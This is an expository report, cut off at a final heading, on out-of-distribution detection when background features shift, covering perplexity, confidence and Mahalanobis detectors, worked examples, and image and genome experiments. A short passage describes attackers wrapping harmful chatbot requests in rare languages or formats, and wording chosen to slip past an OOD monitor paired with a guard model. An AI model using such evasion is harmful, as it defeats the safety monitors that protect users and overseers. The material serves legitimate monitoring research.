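# Out-of-distribution detection when background features shift: what density estimation catches and what it misses

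## Background features, task signal and the detectors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means determining whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). Detection matters because classifiers tend to give no warning when they are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) observed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a network can be badly wrong and still report a high probability for its answer. A system that detects an unfamiliar input can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

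*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) sorts out-of-distribution (OOD) text into two kinds, which two of its examples illustrate. In the first, a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative, is trained on film reviews and then given book reviews. Praise and complaints read much the same, and "best" and "beautifully" still signal approval, but "book" replaces "movie" and authors replace actors. The two labels still fit every review. In the second, a dialogue system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. The customer may write exactly as other customers do, but none of the system's labels is correct.

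### Two kinds of feature, two kinds of shift

Arora and colleagues start from a representation $\phi(x)$ of an input $x$, that is, some numerical description of it, and assume that it splits into two parts that do not overlap and are independent of each other:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)], \qquad p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$$

The semantic features $\phi_s$ carry the task signal. The background features $\phi_b$ are everything else. What puts a feature on one side or the other is its relation to the label $y$:

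$$p(\phi_b(x)\mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)) \ \text{for every } y, \qquad p(\phi_s(x)\mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

In film reviews, "movie" is a background feature if it appears as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, while "beautifully" is a semantic feature because it appears more often in positive ones. The probabilities that define these categories come from the true data distribution, not from a model's estimate of it. A background shift is a change between training and test data that is mainly in the background features $\phi_b$, and a semantic shift is one that is mainly in the semantic features $\phi_s$.

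Whether a feature is background therefore depends on the task. Topic is background for a sentiment classifier, but it is the entire signal for a classifier that sorts news stories by subject. For a safety monitor that labels inputs "safe" or "unsafe", language and formatting would normally be background.

Real text does not divide cleanly into background features and task signal. The word "page-turner" gives a verdict and also shows that the review is about a book, so it belongs to both parts. War films may get better reviews than comedies, in which case genre is not independent of the label. Arora and colleagues say they assume disjoint parts for simplicity. They also accept that both shifts often happen together, and they label each pair of datasets by the dominant shift, which takes some judgement. They leave out "task shift", in which the input belongs to another task altogether, because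 users usually know what a system is for. That reasoning is fair for a review classifier but harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already introduced this split in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, while trying to recognise DNA from bacterial classes absent from the training data. They treat each position of an input as coming from either a background component, which reflects population-level statistics, or a semantic component, which holds patterns specific to the ID data. An image has a backdrop and objects, a text has stop words and words that carry meaning, and a genome has background sequence and motifs, which are short characteristic patterns. They too assumed, for simplicity, that the two components are independent.

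Ren and colleagues counted an input as OOD only if its class was new, so they treated the background as a nuisance, and their likelihood-ratio method tries to cancel it out. Arora and colleagues kept the split between semantic and background features but considered a change of background worth detecting. They also defined the split slightly differently. For text, "movie" would be semantic under the older definition, because it is not a stop word, but background under the newer one.

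Image researchers mostly use the term "covariate shift". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a shift that preserves labels, such as a move from natural images to cartoons or from handwriting to type. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes attributes that can vary freely while the category stays the same. For language, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) lists changes of domain, sub-population and style as the common non-semantic shifts. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also counts adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool a model, as covariate shift. These terms differ slightly in scope, but all refer to roughly what Arora and colleagues call background shift.

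Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, separated semantic shift from background shift in an experiment. They took a collection of images that shows the same classes in several styles and divided the classes into groups A and B. With photographs of group A as the ID data, photographs of group B give a semantic shift, sketches of group A give a background shift, and sketches of group B give both.

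### Three detectors

A detector gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Most of the evidence on background shift concerns three such scores.

**Perplexity.** A density estimation detector fits the distribution of the training inputs and flags whatever that distribution makes improbable. For text the usual tool is a language model, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability in the light of the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

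$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\right\}$$

Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. High perplexity means surprising text. Arora and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which gives the reciprocal of perplexity, so low scores mark OOD inputs in their paper. Below, "perplexity" has its usual meaning.

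Dividing by $T$ matters because every extra token makes a text less probable as a whole, so total probability mostly measures length. Arora and colleagues scored reviews by their total probability under a language model fitted to IMDB film reviews, which are about a paragraph long. Nearly all the one- or two-sentence reviews from another dataset ranked as more normal than the IMDB reviews. Perplexity removes most of this length bias and needs no labels, only examples of ID text.

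**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** A confidence detector reads the output of a classifier. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to one. The detector keeps the largest:

$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_{k}\, p(y=k\mid x)$$

The detector flags an input when the classifier's confidence score is low. A well-calibrated classifier's confidence matches its chance of being right, which is usually lower on OOD data. Arora and colleagues therefore call this the "calibration method". With two classes, the score cannot fall below 0.5. A film-review classifier might give 0.97 to a rave review and 0.55 to a mixed one. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector would flag the mixed review even though it is an ordinary film review.

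Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed MSP as a baseline, warned against treating it as real confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. MSP can still work as a detector because detection depends only on how scores compare, and OOD inputs tend to score lower than ID inputs, even when both scores are high.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked inside the classifier instead. They ran the training inputs through a finished network and recorded the activations $f(x)$ of the layer just before the output. From these they computed a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The distance of a new input to the nearest class is

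$$D(x) = \min_{c}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

and a large distance marks the input as OOD. (Lee and colleagues use $-D(x)$, so that a high score means ID.) The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. If two uncorrelated activations have variances 4 and 1, an input that lies 2 units from the mean along the first adds 4/4 = 1 to $D$, and one that lies 2 units away along the second adds 4/1 = 4.

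This score is also a kind of density estimate because, up to constants, it is the negative log-density of the activations under the nearest fitted Gaussian. Lee and colleagues chose Gaussians because a Gaussian model with a shared covariance yields class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. That makes the choice natural, but it does not prove that real activations are Gaussian. Arora and colleagues group the method with calibration methods, while Li and colleagues group it with feature-based ones. How strongly the score responds to a background shift depends on how much information about the background the activations retain.

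Li and colleagues' more basic objection is that detectors built on classifiers don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign, but a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane. Mahalanobis distance measures whether the activations are unusual. Perplexity seems a more direct measure because it scores the input itself, but Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, caution that models which estimate density token by token or pixel by pixel can give unfamiliar inputs higher likelihood than familiar ones.

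### Thresholds and error rates

Suppose a perplexity detector scores 20 film reviews (ID) and 20 book reviews (OOD). Ten of the film reviews have a perplexity of 20, six have 30 and four have 50. One book review has a perplexity of 25, five have 40 and fourteen have 60. The number of reviews of each kind that the detector flags as OOD depends on the threshold.

| Flag if perplexity exceeds | Book reviews caught (recall) | Film reviews flagged (false-positive rate) |
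|---|---|---|
| 55 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| 35 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 22 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of ID inputs that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. FAR95 is the false alarm rate when recall is 95%, so lower is better. In the example it is 20%.

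AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. Here, book reviews and film reviews form 400 pairs. The fourteen book reviews at 60 outscore all twenty film reviews (280 pairs), the five at 40 outscore sixteen each (80 pairs), and the one at 25 outscores ten (10 pairs). That makes 370 of 400, an AUROC of 92.5%. Guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rate OOD inputs as more normal than ID ones, so its scores are misleading unless someone knows to reverse them.

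Papers differ on which class they call "positive", which makes their tables easy to misread. In FAR95, OOD inputs are the positive class. Lee and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so at their 95% operating point, 95% of ID inputs pass. On the scores above, the threshold must be 50 or higher to let through at least 19 of the 20 film reviews, which also lets through six book reviews (30%). The same detector therefore scores 20% under the first convention and 30% under the second. Its AUROC is the same under both.

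These rates also don't measure what share of alarms are correct. Suppose 100 book reviews arrive among 9,900 film reviews. At the threshold of 35, the detector catches 95 of the book reviews but also flags 1,980 film reviews, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a second, precision-based measure for this reason. An operator who has to deal with every false alarm may prefer to fix the false-positive rate first and accept the resulting recall. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, describe a threshold that only 1% of safe ID conversations exceed. Setting such a threshold also requires no OOD data.

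### Catching a shift and gaining by it

An evaluation of detectors on background features should test both whether the detector catches the shift and whether catching it helps. AUROC and FAR95 measure only the first. If the sentiment classifier is as accurate on book reviews as on film reviews, a detector that catches 19 of the 20 book reviews mostly holds back correct answers.

Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial because people generally expect a model to cope with a new style or domain, and only a new class makes a correct answer impossible. Arora and colleagues suggest that domain adaptation (making the model work in the new domain) may be the better response when mainly the background shifts.

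Sometimes, though, a change in background is worth flagging. Wang and colleagues describe a car whose vision system learned to recognise other cars by day and then has to drive at night. The categories are familiar, but performance is likely to drop. Yang and colleagues add medical images and other high-risk uses, where a model should answer only on data like its training data. In all these cases, the flag is useful only if unfamiliar backgrounds are linked to errors, which needs checking case by case.

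Attackers can choose their background features. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot may put the request in an odd format or a rare language that the model's safety training did not cover. A detector that reacts to the format or language could then stop the attack without recognising that the request is harmful. The attacker could also look for wording that seems ordinary to the detector.

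Feng and colleagues built their benchmark around a combined monitor of this sort. The monitor pairs an OOD detector with a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, and flags a conversation if either one does. Recall in their benchmark is the share of misaligned conversations caught, so it comes closer to measuring usefulness than an OOD score alone does. To test for false alarms, they included 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which differ only in background features. They point out that developers can add such harmless anomalies to the training data so that they no longer count as OOD. A harmful request in Swahili would then also stand out less by its language, and the monitor would rely more on the guard model to catch it.

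## What theory and simulation predict

Perplexity is based on an estimate of $p(x)$, the probability of the input, and confidence is based on an estimate of $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. Arora and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that if background features are independent of the label, they affect $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$.

### Why the background cancels

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label as $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ divided by the sum of the same product over all labels. Splitting the input into its background part $\phi_b$ and its semantic part $\phi_s$ turns this into

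$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(\phi_b\mid y')\,p(\phi_s\mid y')\,p(y')}=\frac{p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(\phi_s\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The second step works because $p(\phi_b\mid y)=p(\phi_b)$ for every label, so this factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. Nothing cancels in the density, so $p(x)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$ keeps both factors.

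Suppose, as an invented example, that positive and negative film reviews are equally common, that "beautifully" appears in 8% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, and that "movie" appears in 40% of both. A review with both words is positive with probability 0.40 × 0.08 / (0.40 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.02) = 0.8. Now replace "movie" with "book", which appears in 0.1% of film reviews of either kind. Every 0.40 becomes 0.001, and the probability that the review is positive is still 0.8. But the probability of seeing both words in a review falls from 2% to 0.005%, a factor of 400.

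An ideal classifier therefore produces the same distribution of confidence scores before and after a pure background shift, so a detector that uses those scores has an AUROC of exactly 50%. The classifier's accuracy doesn't change either, so detecting the shift has no benefit in this idealised case.

Tian (2021) arrives at a similar division in a different way in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Tian starts from the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and derives one score for changes of style and another for changes of meaning, arguing that a detector needs to be sensitive to both.

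### The simulation

Arora and colleagues checked the prediction on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities, so that no detector could fail through poor training. They drew inputs from two equally common classes, each a Gaussian with unit variance in all 200 dimensions. The class means are +1 and −1 in the semantic dimensions, and both are 0 in the background dimensions. The ideal classifier adds up the semantic values, each with a weight of 2, and gives the background values no weight.

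The semantic-shift simulation kept 40 semantic and 160 background dimensions throughout and changed which features distinguish the classes. The overlap rate $r$ is the share of the original semantic features that the shifted data keep. The simulation varied $r$ in steps of 10%, with 20 random trials at each step. The paper states that a larger $r$ means a stronger shift, but this contradicts its own definition, because at $r=1$ the shifted data keep every semantic feature and there is no shift. The results fit the definition. Both detectors are near chance at full overlap and near perfect at zero overlap, and the confidence detector is generally ahead in between.

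The background-shift simulation moved both class means by the same amount in every background dimension and varied how many of the 200 dimensions were background, in steps of 20. The density detector improved as the shift grew, while the confidence detector stayed at chance.

That line had to be flat because the classifier's background weights are exactly zero. The simulation illustrates the algebra but doesn't test whether real classifiers and language models behave this way. On real text, Arora and colleagues found the same pattern for most pairs of datasets. The algebra leaves open how large a background shift must be before a density detector finds it.

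### A worked example in 200 dimensions

The figures in this example were calculated for this report and are not results from the paper. The example uses the same 200 dimensions, 160 of them background, and shifts each background value by 0.5, or half a standard deviation. Because the two classes lie far apart, ranking inputs by density here amounts to ranking them by squared distance from the nearest class mean.

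For in-distribution inputs, each dimension adds 1 to the squared distance on average, with a variance of 2. Over 200 dimensions, the squared distance therefore averages about 200, with a standard deviation of 20. A dimension displaced by 0.5 adds 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on average, with a variance of 3. If 160 background dimensions are displaced by this amount, the average squared distance rises by 40, to 240, and the standard deviation rises to about 24. The two distributions overlap, and the AUROC is about 90%. If only 40 dimensions are background, the average rises to 210 and the AUROC is about 63%.

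A detector that knew in advance that the background values would all rise could ignore the semantic dimensions and average the 160 background values. That average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08 for ID inputs, and a mean of 0.5 for shifted inputs, which is more than six standard deviations higher. The AUROC is nearly 100%, and it is still 99% with 40 background dimensions.

A semantic shift also has a squared displacement of 40 if the new classes keep 20 of the 40 semantic features, lose the other 20, and differ along 20 dimensions that used to be background. In that case, 40 dimensions are off by 1 each.

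| Shift | Density | Detector that knows the direction | Ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 background dimensions moved by 0.5 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| 40 background dimensions moved by 0.5 | 63% | 99% | 50% |
| Half of the 40 semantic features replaced | 90% | 100% | 99% |

The density detector gets the same 90% for the semantic shift as for the larger background shift because its score depends only on distance. Confidence does much better on the semantic shift because training on labels has already given the classifier a direction, the line between the two classes, along which it adds up semantic values. That sum averages 40 for ID inputs and 20 for the shifted ones, with a standard deviation of about 6 for both.

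### Why a density detector misses small shifts

Squared distance adds up random variation from all 200 dimensions, including those that have not shifted, so each unshifted dimension adds noise that makes the shift harder to detect. If 160 of 3,200 dimensions were displaced instead of 160 of 200, the same displacement would give an AUROC of about 64%.

Detection is harder when the direction of the shift is unknown, and a cleverer score can't avoid this in general. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) restates a result by the statisticians Ingster and Suslina that, when the direction is unknown, the smallest shift a test can reliably detect grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions. Sixteen times as many dimensions therefore require a shift twice as long. A test on squared distance achieves this rate, and no test has a better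 one in the worst case. *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017) gives an equivalent rule of thumb, that the squared length of the shift must be large compared with the square root of the number of dimensions. For 200 dimensions that root is about 14, which is why the shift with squared length 40 in the example was fairly easy to find and the one with squared length 10 wasn't.

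Real classifiers show the same dilution. Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance in four image classifiers, first on all the activations and then on only the directions most useful for the OOD dataset being tested. Using only those directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required the OOD data, and directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. A proof also shows that no detector works for every shift.

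In text, each token is roughly one dimension. Ren and colleagues write the log-probability of a sequence as a sum over background positions plus a sum over semantic positions, and they worry that the background sum may dominate. Suppose a review has 90 background tokens and 10 that express the verdict, and its perplexity is 20. If each background token becomes less probable by a factor of 1.65, perplexity rises to about 31. The same change in the ten verdict tokens raises it only to 21. A perplexity detector is sensitive to topic and style largely because most of the words in a text reflect topic and style.

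### When the shift makes inputs more probable

A density contains the background term, but a background shift does not necessarily lower the density. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a one-dimensional example. The training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The test data also have mean 0 but a much smaller variance, so they cluster where the model's density is highest. Their average density is therefore higher than that of the training data, and the detector ranks the two groups the wrong way round even though the density model is perfect.

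In 200 dimensions the reversal is almost total. If the 160 background values keep their means but their standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the average squared distance drops from 200 to 80. Nearly every shifted input then seems more normal than nearly every ID input, and the AUROC is close to 0%. Text that is more uniform than the training text could have this effect.

One remedy is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high or low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, explain the reasoning behind this "typicality test". The density of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell around it, at a distance of about 14 in 200 dimensions. A squared distance of 80 is six standard deviations below the ID average, so the test would flag it.

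Zhang and Wischik conclude more generally that if the shifted distribution is known, the best score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the input under the shifted distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score has a higher AUROC. For the displaced background above, this ratio depends only on the sum of the background values, so it is equivalent to the detector that was given the direction of the shift. Thresholding a plain density is the special case that assumes the shifted distribution is constant, as if OOD inputs were equally likely to lie anywhere. That assumption is implausible for book reviews, though someone who knows nothing about the coming shift may not have a much better one.

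### When the background predicts the label

The cancellation depends on the background being independent of the label, and training data often break this condition. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) studies photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. Habitat isn't essential to recognising the bird, but it helps to predict the label, so it wouldn't count as background under Arora and colleagues' definition.

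Ming and colleagues show that the optimal classifier for such data gives the habitat features a weight. They then consider an input with no task signal. If the two classes are equally common, the classifier's probability for the first class is

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta u}}$$

where $u$ measures the background along the direction that predicts the label and $\beta$ measures how strongly it does so. Any confidence below 100% is possible if $u$ is large enough. With $\beta=1$, a value of $u=2.3$ already gives 99%. A photograph of a lake with no bird in it can therefore look like a certain waterbird.

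Ming and colleagues tested this with pictures of land and water that contain no birds. They varied $r$, which in their paper is both the share of waterbirds shown against water and the share of landbirds shown against land. Their detector was the energy score, computed from the classifier's raw class scores. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass.

| Share of birds in their usual habitat | Birdless scenes that pass | AUROC |
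|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 59.9% | 88.5% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 81.0% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 79.8% |

The pass rates had a standard deviation of 12 or 13 points across four training runs, so the increase is less certain than it appears from the averages, although two other image tasks showed similar trends. Correlation explains only part of the failure, because more than half of the empty scenes still pass in the first row, where habitat carries no information about the label. The clearest sign that the classifier used habitat is that it called 93.9% of the water scenes waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes landbirds.

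These scenes are a semantic shift because they keep a familiar background and lose the task signal. The correlation has a different effect under a background shift, as a small change to the 200-dimensional example shows. In this version, each of the 160 background values averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. The ideal classifier now gives each value a weight of 0.2, and its log-odds average +83 for the first class and −83 for the second. Raising every background value by 0.5 adds 16 to the log-odds of every input. The average for the first class moves to +99, so the classifier becomes more confident on those inputs, while the average for the second moves to −67, so it becomes less confident. The two effects balance, and the AUROC is still 50%. A confidence detector can therefore react to every shifted input and still be useless overall, because it flags one class and passes the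 other.

Correlation between background and label can also cause confident errors. When a landbird is photographed over water, the background is evidence for the wrong label, and if it is strong enough, it can outweigh the evidence from the bird. If 90% of landbirds in training appear over land and the other 10% over water, neither the bird, the habitat nor their combination is new, so a density estimate gives only a weak warning.

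Ming and colleagues prove that training a classifier to ignore features whose meaning changes between settings may not stop it from relying on the background. If there are no more training environments than background features, and the environments' average backgrounds are linearly independent, then some combination of background features predicts the label equally well in every training environment. A classifier that uses this combination behaves the same in all of them, as the training requires, and makes fewer errors than one that uses only the task signal. The first condition is easy to meet with a handful of environments and hundreds of background features.

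### When a classifier encodes the background anyway

Even without any correlation, training does not necessarily set a network's weights on background features to exactly zero. Arora and colleagues found that a larger classifier closed the gap with the language model on one background shift, and they speculate that its internal representation retains some background features. Retaining them would help a Mahalanobis detector most.

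Results from Ming and colleagues fit that idea. With 70% of birds in their usual habitat, they tested images that had neither the birds nor the habitats of the training data, such as photographs of house numbers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 47.5% of these unfamiliar images, while the Mahalanobis detector accepted only 0.8%. The rates were much closer on the birdless land and water scenes, at 74.7% and 69.4%. The activations evidently hold information that the final confidence score loses. It is harder to say how much of that information concerns the background, because the unfamiliar images also differ from the training data in content.

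In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images without ink marks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, then tested detectors on images with ink on the skin. The ink is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. To rule out other differences between the images, they digitally recoloured the colour charts that appear in some photographs. Across seven benchmarks, most of the 40 detection methods did significantly worse when the unfamiliar object looked unlike the part of the image relevant to the task.

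Anthony and colleagues attribute this to Mahalanobis distance giving little weight to directions in which the training data vary widely. They found that differences in ink colour lay mainly in such directions, and that removing these directions reduced the effect for several methods. The drop was larger for detectors that use activations than for those that use confidence. A classifier that encodes background features may therefore catch some background shifts, but which ones depends on what it learned for its task, so a developer would have trouble predicting them before testing.

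### When the two parts cannot be separated

The derivation also needs a stronger condition than those Arora and colleagues state. Writing $p(x\mid y)$ as a product requires the two parts to be independent within each class, which does not follow from the independence they assume.

The word "unpredictable" is usually praise in a film review and a complaint in a car review. Suppose that the two kinds of review are equally common and equally likely to be positive, and that the word appears equally often in both but marks a positive review 90% of the time for films and 30% of the time for cars. A classifier that ignored the topic would put the chance of a positive review at 60% when it saw the word, which is wrong for both. The ideal classifier has to use the topic, so a change in the mix of topics can change its confidence. Such a change can also cause errors, since a classifier trained only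 on film reviews would read "unpredictable" as praise in a car review.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that the density of a continuous input depends on how the input is represented, which is a problem when nobody knows which features are the right ones. For example, if a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$, the density at 0.9 is nine times the density at 0.1, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. Squaring $x$ loses no information, but $x^2$ has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so neither value looks more anomalous than the other. They prove that a suitable change of representation can give the points any ranking, even when the density model is perfect. The weight a density detector gives the background therefore depends partly on the chosen representation.

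The dependence of density on representation is more of a problem for pixels and activations than for words. Recoding a text without loss leaves its total probability unchanged, although perplexity still depends on the number of tokens. Classifier probabilities and likelihood ratios avoid the problem because a change of representation multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that splitting an input into background and semantic parts isn't always easy, and their likelihood-ratio method doesn't require it. They train a second model on inputs with random substitutions, which damage the meaningful patterns but leave the general composition mostly intact, and divide the first model's likelihood by the second's. The background then cancels, as it does in Bayes' rule, but only if both models capture it equally well.

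## Experiments on images and genomes

A background shift can raise or lower an input's density, and in image models the increase can be very large. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on one image dataset and then scored images from another. The models, which estimate the density $p(x)$ of a whole image, often assigned higher likelihood to images from the second dataset.

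### House numbers outscore the training photographs

The main experiments used Glow, a model that turns an image into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, so it can compute the image's density exactly. Scores are in bits per dimension, $-\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$ for an image with $D$ pixel values, so a lower score means a more probable image. This measure is the image counterpart of perplexity, which is $2^b$ for a text that averages $b$ bits per token.

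| Training data | New images from the same collection | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of foreign scores lies towards the high-likelihood end, so outliers do not explain the averages. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same with a model of celebrity faces tested on SVHN, and with a model of ImageNet photographs tested on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and the variational autoencoder also behaved this way on the two pairs in the table. Averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training,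 so stopping early would not have helped.

The effect does not run both ways. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, as one would hope. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry through variance. They approximate the log-density around the average image $x_0$ and assume that both collections share this average, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The difference in average log-likelihood between the foreign distribution $q$ and the training distribution $p^*$ is then

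$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the two covariance matrices. If the log-density curves downwards from the average, as a Gaussian's does, a foreign collection with less variance gets a higher likelihood. Summed over pixel positions, the variances of SVHN in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, the sign of the result is the same whatever the model's parameters. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much like the background values with a reduced spread in the 200-dimensional example above.

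The approximation is crude, as the team acknowledged, but it predicts that reducing the variance of pixel values will raise an image's likelihood. The team tested this by pulling every pixel value towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

### Background pixels and the likelihood ratio

Ren and colleagues traced the failure to background pixels. They trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST and got an AUROC of 9.1% against MNIST, far below the 50% expected from guessing. An image's likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Digits are thin, so they leave much more of the frame black than a coat or a bag does. Per-pixel likelihood maps showed that the black area contributed most of the likelihood in both datasets.

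Their remedy was the likelihood ratio described earlier. The second model had the same design as the first, and they usually replaced between 10% and 20% of the pixel values in its training images at random. Write $\theta$ for the original model, $\theta_0$ for the second one, and $x_B$ and $x_S$ for the background and semantic parts of an input. If the two parts are independent, the log of the ratio splits in two:

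$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)}+\log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}\approx\log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

The approximation holds if both models assign the background about the same probability, so that the background term is close to zero. A low ratio marks an input as OOD.

An example with made-up 100-pixel images shows the effect. Suppose a black pixel takes 0.1 bits to encode under either model. A garment pixel takes 3 bits under the original model, which has learned what clothes look like, and 5 bits under the second model, which has not. Neither model has learned digits, so a pixel in a digit's stroke takes 6 bits under both. The garment covers 50 pixels and the digit covers 10. In the last row, the garment lies on a patterned cloth whose pixels take 3 bits under either model.

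| Picture | Bits, original model | Bits, second model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment on black | 155 | 255 | 100 |
| Digit on black | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| Garment on patterned cloth | 300 | 400 | 100 |

Likelihood alone ranks the digit as far more normal than the garment on a black background, and the likelihood ratio reverses the order. The real scores followed the same pattern, with the log ratios of MNIST images clustered around zero and those of Fashion-MNIST images mostly positive.

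Ren and colleagues also tested the method on bacterial DNA, using discovery dates to separate familiar classes of bacteria from unfamiliar ones. The ID data came from ten classes discovered before 2011 and the test data from sixty discovered after 2016, all cut into sequences of 250 bases. The density model was an LSTM, an older type of sequence model, which predicted each base from the ones before it. Its likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of bases that are G or C. This share describes the overall make-up of a genome and ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, so an unfamiliar bacterium could score as normal because of its GC-content. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content.

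| ID and OOD data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Known and newly discovered bacteria | 62.6% | 75.5% |

These are averages over repeated runs, so the first figure differs slightly from the 9.1% above. The gain on genomes is much smaller. Even with the ratio, the detector ranks a quarter of the pairs wrongly, and it does worse on new classes that are genetically close to known ones. It still beat the classifier-based detectors on that task. MSP reached 63.4%, an average over 20 classifiers reached 69.5%, and the Mahalanobis detector reached 52.5%, though it had reached 94.2% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Ren and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis detector did worse on genomes because new bacteria sit among the known ones on the same family tree, whereas digits are well separated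 from clothes.

The ratio requires a substitution rate and, in its best version, a penalty on large weights in the second model. These settings also call for some caution, because the team chose them using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. Without the penalty, the AUROC on genomes was 73.2%.

### The cost of cancelling the background

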